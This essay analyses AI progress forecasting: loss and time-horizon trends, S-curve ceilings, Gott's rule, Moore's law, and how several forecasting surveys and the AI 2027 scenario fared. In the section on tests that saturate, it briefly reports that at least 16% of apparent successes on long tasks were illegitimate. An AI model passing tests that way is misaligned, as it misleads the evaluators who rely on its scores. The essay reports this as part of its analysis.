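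Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since said the speed-up could be anywhere from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

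Neither the ECI nor METR's own new index shows a break in early 2026 to match the dramatic jump in capability that extending this line would predict. Techkoll also reports no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

Earlier models fit this explanation. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Of the two measures, only the ECI showed the acceleration of 2024, and only the loss showed whatever changed in early 2026.

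It is also unclear whether the faster fall will last. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once.

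The catch-up explanation is at least as plausible as a permanent change. If it is right, the best guide to the future rate is the average over the whole period, about 0.04 a year, which is twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This gives the catch-up explanation some support, though the two companies used different test data, so the comparison is rough.

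The shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried about it and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, which can affect the scores.

### Tests that run out or change

Any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated only weeks after the set was released. When a model passes almost every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the set, and a few results can change the estimate substantially. Some of those results may also be wrong. According to Metavert, a review found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

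METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. This was necessary, but changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. Over three years, the shorter doubling time implies 330-fold growth instead of 100-fold.

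Epoch AI's index avoids some of this by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but its scores also depend on the statistical model behind them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI changed that model to get better estimates of uncertainty. A long-range forecast of either measure should therefore state which version will be used to judge it.

### Ceilings that are invisible in advance

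Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens toward a ceiling. Knowing AI's ceiling would be very useful, but data from before the curve starts to flatten contain almost no information about it.

The table compares two S-curves, with ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours. In both, the time horizon is 12 hours now and doubles every four months while it is far below the ceiling.

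| | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| One year ago | 1.7 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Now | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| In one year | 52 hours | 95 hours |
| In two years | 90 hours | 710 hours |
| In three years | 99 hours | 3,800 hours |

The two curves' past values differ by less than 15%. METR's data couldn't show a difference that small, because its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. But three years ahead, one curve is almost 40 times as high as the other.

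METR declines to fit an S-curve for this reason. It has seen no slowdown in the time horizon, and small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The choice is sensible, but it means the exponential line on METR's chart is not evidence against a ceiling. A forecaster who wants to include a ceiling has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the limits on electricity and computing.

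### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also steepen if AI systems start doing much of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

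Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the speed-up is self-reinforcing, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

The date depends heavily on how strongly the effect compounds. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months. They would take 80 months if each took 5% less time, and forever if the doubling time stayed constant. Sornette's model of stock-market bubbles has the same weakness because it also adds up a series of shrinking gaps. Nobody can tell 5% from 10% using a handful of noisy doubling times. In reality, something would also limit the process before it reached infinity.

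A more ordinary explanation for what happened at Anthropic is that it may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the ECI down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still growing in late 2026, and found that each company had sped up once. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

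If Anthropic was catching up, its line should stay straight at the new, steeper slope, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep rising. Telling these explanations apart would take at least several more models, and by then much of the period that forecasters want to predict would be over.

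## Estimating remaining duration from age

A forecaster who doesn't trust any trend line can still use a boom's age to estimate how much longer it will last. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old, and told a friend there was a 50% chance it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published his method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it there to estimate how long humanity will survive.

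### Gott's rule

Gott assumed that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's lifetime. Suppose something has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. It will last at least Y more years if T is at least t + Y. In that case the share of its lifetime that has already passed, t/T, is at most t/(t + Y). Since that share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1,

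P(at least Y more years) = t / (t + Y).

The AI boom that began with ChatGPT was four years old at the end of November 2026. Setting the formula to 50% gives Y = t, so the boom has an even chance of lasting another four years, to November 2030. The 50% interval for the remaining time runs from a third of the boom's age to three times its age, or 1.3 to 12 years. The 95% interval runs from 1/39 of its age to 39 times its age, or about 0.1 to 156 years, which puts the end between January 2027 and 2182.

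Gott's 95% intervals have a good record. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports that they were right for 295 (94.6%) of the 312 world leaders for whom the outcome was known. He also made predictions for the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals.

The intervals are calibrated, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they are very wide. The top of each interval is 1,521 times the bottom. The musical *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days when its interval was calculated, and the prediction would have been correct if the show had closed at any time between 100 days and 415 years later.

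### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know how old the thing is. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) gives the example of a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes. If the prisoner wakes up and can't see the timer, the current time is equally likely to be any point in the half hour. If the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed, exactly ten minutes are left, but Gott's rule gives a one-in-three chance that less than ten minutes are left. For a woman on her 50th birthday, the rule gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

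Caves argues that once forecasters know the age, they should start with their earlier beliefs about total duration, rule out durations shorter than that age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Assuming that the present is a random moment adds nothing at that point.

Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six over ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, but Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had since died and that he would have won every bet.

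Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest ones, which are special by definition. This is a fair defense of the rule's overall record, but it doesn't help someone estimate how much longer a particular dog will live when they can see that it is old.

Gott accepts that data on similar cases can give narrower intervals than his rule, which estimates remaining duration from age alone. He uses Bill Clinton's presidency as an example. When Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the rule gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits and the odds of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days. Gott also wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests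 are there to see it begin and so aren't observing it at a random time.

Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the "best bet" when a forecaster can't identify any time scale for the process. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland describe such a case, in which a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been erupting for minutes and another that has been erupting for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer. But few real processes are so poorly understood, and Monton and Kierland agree that the exact formula is wrong for marriages, about which people know a lot.

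### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. Under the rule, a four-year-old boom has a 20% chance of ending within a year, and an eight-year-old boom has an 11% chance.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that a forecaster can grow more confident that a boom will last as it ages, even if the boom isn't getting sturdier. Suppose a boom has a constant hazard rate, but the forecaster doesn't know what it is and initially considers every rate from zero up to some high maximum equally likely. Fragile booms tend to end early, so each year of survival is evidence that this boom is one of the sturdier ones. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls, although the hazard itself never changes. Once the boom has lasted long enough, the forecaster's probability that a boom of age t years will last Y more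 years approaches t/(t + Y), which is Gott's rule.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used similar reasoning two centuries ago to estimate the chance that a run of n successes would end on the next try. His answer was 1/(n + 2). For a boom that has survived four years, that gives a 17% chance of ending in the fifth, close to Gott's 20%.

The effect can appear even if booms become more fragile with age. If the hazard rises in proportion to age but the forecaster doesn't know how steeply, Ord's formula for the probability of lasting Y more years approaches (t/(t + Y))². The table applies both versions to a four-year-old boom and compares them with a hazard known to be 20% a year.

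| Further years | Constant hazard, size unknown | Rising hazard, steepness unknown | Hazard known to be 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| 10 | 29% | 8% | 11% |

If the hazard rises with age, the median remaining time is only 1.7 years, but it still grows as the boom gets older. Someone who is certain that a boom becomes more likely to end as it ages can therefore still expect an old boom to have more time left than a young one.

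The Lindy effect disappears if the forecaster knows the hazard (the chance that a boom ends in a given year) and it is constant, at 20% for example, because the boom's age then gives no information about how much longer it will last. The effect also fades if the hazard can't be close to zero. For example, if a forecaster is sure that every boom has at least a 5% chance of ending each year, the median remaining time can never exceed about 14 years, however old the boom is. The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, as the human death rate does in later life.

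Ord also explains how a forecasting method can have a good overall record but still give bad forecasts in individual cases. If someone estimated each person's remaining years in every year of that person's life, and always gave the person's current age as the answer, half the estimates would be too high and half too low. But the estimates for children would be decades too short, and those for 80-year-olds decades too long.

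### When the boom began, and who is asking

The rule's median estimate of remaining duration always equals the boom's age, so the predicted end date depends on when the boom is taken to have begun. The next table applies the rule to four possible starting points for AI.

| Starting point | Age in late 2026 | Median remaining | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 0.7 to 6 years |
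| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 4 years | 1.3 to 12 years |
| Neural network wins image contest, 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 5 to 42 years |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 years | 70 years | 23 to 210 years |

These could all be reasonable estimates for different things. Research on AI could easily continue for 70 years after the investment boom ends. But two people who date the same investment boom from 2012 and 2022 would get estimates a decade apart, and the rule gives no way to tell which of them is right.

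The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same problem of definition. Its example is the bathing machine, a wheeled hut in which swimmers used to change on the beach. The earliest evidence of one is from 1735, and hardly any remained in use by the early 1920s. Gott's rule predicts a longer remaining life the older something is, so its estimate is always longest just before the end. In 1920 the rule would have given bathing machines an even chance of lasting past 2105.

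The present may also not be a random moment in the boom. People ask how long a boom will last once it has become large, or once share prices have started to fall, as they had in autumn 2026. Suppose the number of people asking doubles every year until the boom ends. About half of the questions would then come in the final year, so a randomly chosen questioner should expect about one more year, not four. Nobody knows how the number of questions will grow, but the example shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether the moment or the questioner is assumed to be random.

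### Reference classes and signs of ageing

Gott and Caves both accept that a forecaster who knows of similar cases should use them, but the forecaster has to choose which cases count as similar. Combining the current AI boom's four years with the two earlier AI booms, and assuming that all three share one unknown constant hazard, gives a median of 12 more years. Industries whose shares have doubled in two years have a much higher hazard, about 3.1% a month, and a median of less than two years before a crash begins. The two medians partly describe different events, the end of an AI boom and the start of a crash, but the choice of reference class can still change the estimate more than any refinement of the formula.

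Economic expansions, the periods of growth between recessions, show how hard it is to tell whether a process becomes more likely to end as it gets older. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, found that US expansions between 1854 and 1938 did, but those after the Second World War did not. A postwar expansion had about a 2% chance of ending in the next month when it was 50 months old, and nearly the same chance at 80 months. He credits the change mainly to a government that actively tried to prevent recessions. A forecaster in 1950 who relied on the earlier record would have wrongly expected the risk to rise with age.

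Rudebusch had only 11 completed postwar expansions to study, and other economists read the evidence differently. *Duration Dependence in US Expansions* estimates that the chance of a recession within a year rises from about 10% after five quarters of growth to 30–40% after more than 35. Economists still disagree about this despite decades of careful records on expansions, so nobody can be confident about whether technology booms become more likely to end as they get older.

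Evidence of a limit is more useful. Gott's rule gives a four-year-old boom a 25% chance of lasting at least another 12 years. But at 60% growth a year, capital expenditure by the four largest companies would pass a fifth of US GDP as early as 2032. A 25% chance is therefore far too high for 12 more years of growth at that pace, though it might be reasonable for a boom in which spending levels off.

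### The many deaths of Moore's law

Engineers have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades, so it is a good case for comparing forecasts based on a trend's age with expert judgment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components that would fit economically on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

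In *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, Moore recalls thinking that the wavelength of visible light would prevent chipmakers from printing features smaller than one micron, a thousandth of a millimeter. He had correctly identified a problem with visible light, but he hadn't foreseen that engineers would switch to ultraviolet, which they did, passing one micron in 1986. The next supposed limit was 0.25 microns, but by about 2003 Intel had reached 0.09, according to *Extending Moore's Law*.

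Later predictions were more specific:

- In 2005 Moore expected the shrinking of transistors to continue for another 10 to 20 years before reaching the size of atoms, according to *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*.
- In 2010 the industry's official roadmap predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to three years after 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.
- In 2013 Robert Colwell of the US military research agency DARPA picked 2020 as the earliest date for the law's death and said he could be talked into 2022. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reports that Colwell expected the last generation of chips to be the one called 7-nanometer.

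Whether these forecasters were right depends on what they were measuring. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled first. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could make smaller transistors run faster without the chip using more power. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, then broke down. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and 20 years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 gigahertz. The chip engineer Doering (2004) had written that the industry was still too far from any ultimate limit for anyone to predict large departures from most of its trends.

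Transistor density kept rising, but more slowly. According to Wikipedia, progress has been slightly below the pace of Moore's law since around 2010. Nvidia's main AI chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 80 billion in 2022, on almost the same area, so density doubled about every two and a half years. That is slower than Moore's law but faster than the 2010 roadmap predicted. Chipmakers later sold 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer chips, so Colwell was wrong about which generation would be the last.

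Cost is the hardest to judge. Transistors got much cheaper for decades, but some chip designers think the price per transistor has barely fallen since about 2012, because each new generation is so expensive to manufacture. This helps explain why Nvidia's Jensen Huang, defending the price of new graphics cards in September 2022, could call Moore's law dead while Intel's Pat Gelsinger disagreed.

Gott's rule did better than Colwell's forecast if the "end" of Moore's law means that density stops rising. In 2013 the trend was 48 years old, so the rule gave it an 84% chance of lasting beyond 2022. But if the law requires density to double every two years, it had probably ended before Colwell made his forecast. In 2005 the rule would have given only an 11% chance of an end by 2010. Engineers who worried about physical limits often got the date wrong, but they had useful information beyond the trend's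 age.

Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law is "always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. This may be a better forecast than it sounds, because someone who believes the trend has a constant 7% chance of ending each year should give a median of about ten more years, however long the trend has already lasted.

Optimists can also get too much credit. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson gives his own record on the law as 38 to 0. Someone who predicts every year that a trend will continue is right every year except the last, so a long winning streak is little evidence that they could recognize the end.

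### Using age as a starting point

Gott's rule gives the AI boom a one-in-three chance of ending within two years, or odds of one to two. A forecaster can adjust these odds by comparing how common a piece of evidence is in booms with less than two years left and in other booms. Suppose heavy borrowing is twice as common in booms with less than two years left. Seeing it would double the odds to one to one, or a 50% probability. If the forecaster then saw a large backlog of paying customers, and such backlogs were half as common in booms with less than two years left as in other booms, the probability would return to one in three.

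Nobody has measured these ratios for technology booms, so a forecaster has to estimate them. But the forecaster can calculate how strong the evidence would need to be. Raising the chance of an end within two years from one in three to 90% would require evidence that is 18 times as common in booms that end within two years as in booms that last longer.

Current information about a case is often much more useful than its age for predicting how long it will last. Caves points out that a play's attendance or a magazine's balance sheet is a better guide to its survival than its age. AI companies publish their spending and cash flow every quarter, so a forecaster has little reason to rely on the boom's age alone.

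## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Most people who forecast AI use their judgment to weigh trends, spending and anything else they know, rather than relying on a single formula. Several groups have recorded such forecasts in enough detail for others to score them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of them with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. The underlying figures mostly support this, but the errors vary by type of question, and some forecasts were too high.

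### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some were superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities both groups assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

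| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four questions are closely related, because rapid improvement in the same language models decided all of them.

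By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

On all six of these questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

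Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is weaker evidence about fast-moving subjects such as AI.

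### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers, and many worked in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people.

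Epoch AI compared the respondents' forecasts with the outcomes. Where the table gives two starting values, the higher one includes o3, which OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
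| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% or 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

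The benchmark forecasts were well calibrated. On average, 81% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome. But there were only five outcomes, all from the same year, and respondents' ranges for revenue were much too narrow.

The combined FrontierMath median was almost perfect, but this also involved a little luck. The median answer given before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median given afterwards was about 10% above it, and these errors largely canceled out.

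The respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance for autonomy, and both did. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose, though they had given that only a 30% chance. Many had reasoned that AI couldn't invent truly new threats, but they underestimated how soon it would give useful help to people with only basic training, which OpenAI's criteria also counted.

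### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel with the most prominent members has done worse so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that has run roughly monthly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

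In summer 2025, the organisers told experts that the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The score at the end of 2025 was about 41%. According to Todd, it reached 94% in September 2026. The median expert had given only a 25% chance that the score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030.

This comparison is partly unfair because the test changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had assumed that at most 10% were wrong in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key has an error, so scores rose when Epoch AI corrected the test. By mid-June, two models scored about 87% on the corrected main set, according to Digital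 Applied (2026).

The panel's forecast was too low even on the old test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% in spring 2026, before the correction. That was almost as high as the panel's forecast for the end of 2027, more than a year and a half later. We can be confident that the experts underestimated progress, but the 94% figure exaggerates the size of their error.

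Their forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd gives a different figure for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and Todd does not say which set he used. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's report that GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems. The model solved five, or 33%, and eight would be 53%. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%, so the two figures are compatible. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to two problems, and when they made it the best models had each solved one. The forecast was too low on either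 figure, but by only three to six problems on a 15-problem set.

METR's task time horizon nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

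Todd, a panel member, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. He says superforecasters underestimated progress most, but this wasn't true of every question. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast that was too fast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding and then improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, all during 2027.

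In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measured quantity with its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, though the figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while a simple average of all the predictions gave 75%.

The scenario's worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%, only about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

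The accuracy of AI 2027's forecast for METR's time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the published graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model that was supposed to have produced the graph.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. But the later grading left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was the big miss on SWE-bench Verified, and dropping it could explain part of the improvement. The update also lists failures that are harder to quantify. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted, and public concern about AI had grown much less than expected in the poll chosen to measure it.

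These grades change the predicted dates considerably. Suppose the scenario placed an event in April 2027, two years after publication. The event would happen in about May 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, in December 2027 at 75%, and in June 2027 at 90%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but published a spreadsheet of every prediction. Not everyone on their team expected events to move this fast. Their 2025 model gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms human programmers, while Lifland's own median was 2030. AI 2027 still came closer than most panels, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

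Todd also judges the forecasts of AI company heads fairly favorably. He thinks people would have done well to assume that anything executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Taking 18 months to deliver something promised in six is a larger proportional error than any in AI 2027's overall grades.

### Famous mathematics problems

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Forecasters used these problems to represent the hardest work AI might ever do.

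The earliest forecasts in the next table come from two surveys of AI researchers that Alexander describes in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Todd reports the 2024 survey. The forecast by a small group on a public forecasting site comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and the expert panel's answers come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

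| Who forecast | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers | 2016 | AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | median 2066 |
| About 740 AI researchers | 2022 | the same | median 2037 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | median about 2054 |
| 14 Metaculus users | about January 2025 | AI alone solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | median December 2033 |
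| The expert panel | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey of researchers was about 28 years too late. Mathematicians have also adopted AI very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

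The panel's forecast for 2027 may still get a good score. The organisers count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. The question for 2027 should therefore resolve as "no", and an expert who gave it 10% would get a near-perfect Brier score of 0.01.

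Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, had read these rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that they were the main reason he gave 2% for 2027. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that a solution might be 12 to 18 months away. The remark impressed Mayland, but many of the panel's more skeptical members ignored or dismissed it. OpenAI announced a solution 20 months after the remark.

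The Clay rules make it hard to tell what the panel believed about mathematics. Some panelists gave low forecasts for 2030 because they expected a delay in awarding a prize, not because they doubted AI. Todd estimated a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Forecasters did worse on revenue than on benchmarks, even though revenue trends are easy to extend. In the AI Digest survey, part of the problem was an old starting figure. The organisers used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, which put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year, but by December it was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct figure, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

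Forecasts were too low again in the first half of 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have revenue of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Forecasts then began to err on the high side. Todd had predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but in October he thought this might be too high. OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion. A forecaster who expected 2025's 4.8-fold increase to repeat would have predicted about $146 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. For that forecast to be right, Anthropic and xAI would have to bring in about $96 billion between them.

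The record on adoption is less clear. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated how much people would use AI. But the organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2%, and the economists who produced it later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the true starting point was the middle of that range, 4.1%, then the panelists overestimated how quickly use would grow, because they expected AI's share of work to double and it grew by about 40%.

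Forecasts of self-driving cars could also turn out too high. The median expert predicted that these cars would provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. Superforecasters predicted 2%. Mayland explains that he gave more weight than most experts did to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city.

Forecasters have done better on jobs and economic output, mainly because they expected little change. Todd and most of the other forecasters he compares expected no large effect on employment or GDP by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. The more interesting forecasts cannot be checked yet. For example, the median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

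Forecast errors on benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to errors on other questions. Someone who raised every AI forecast after being surprised by FrontierMath scores would have improved their revenue forecasts for 2025 but made their forecasts of public concern even worse.

### Three sources of error

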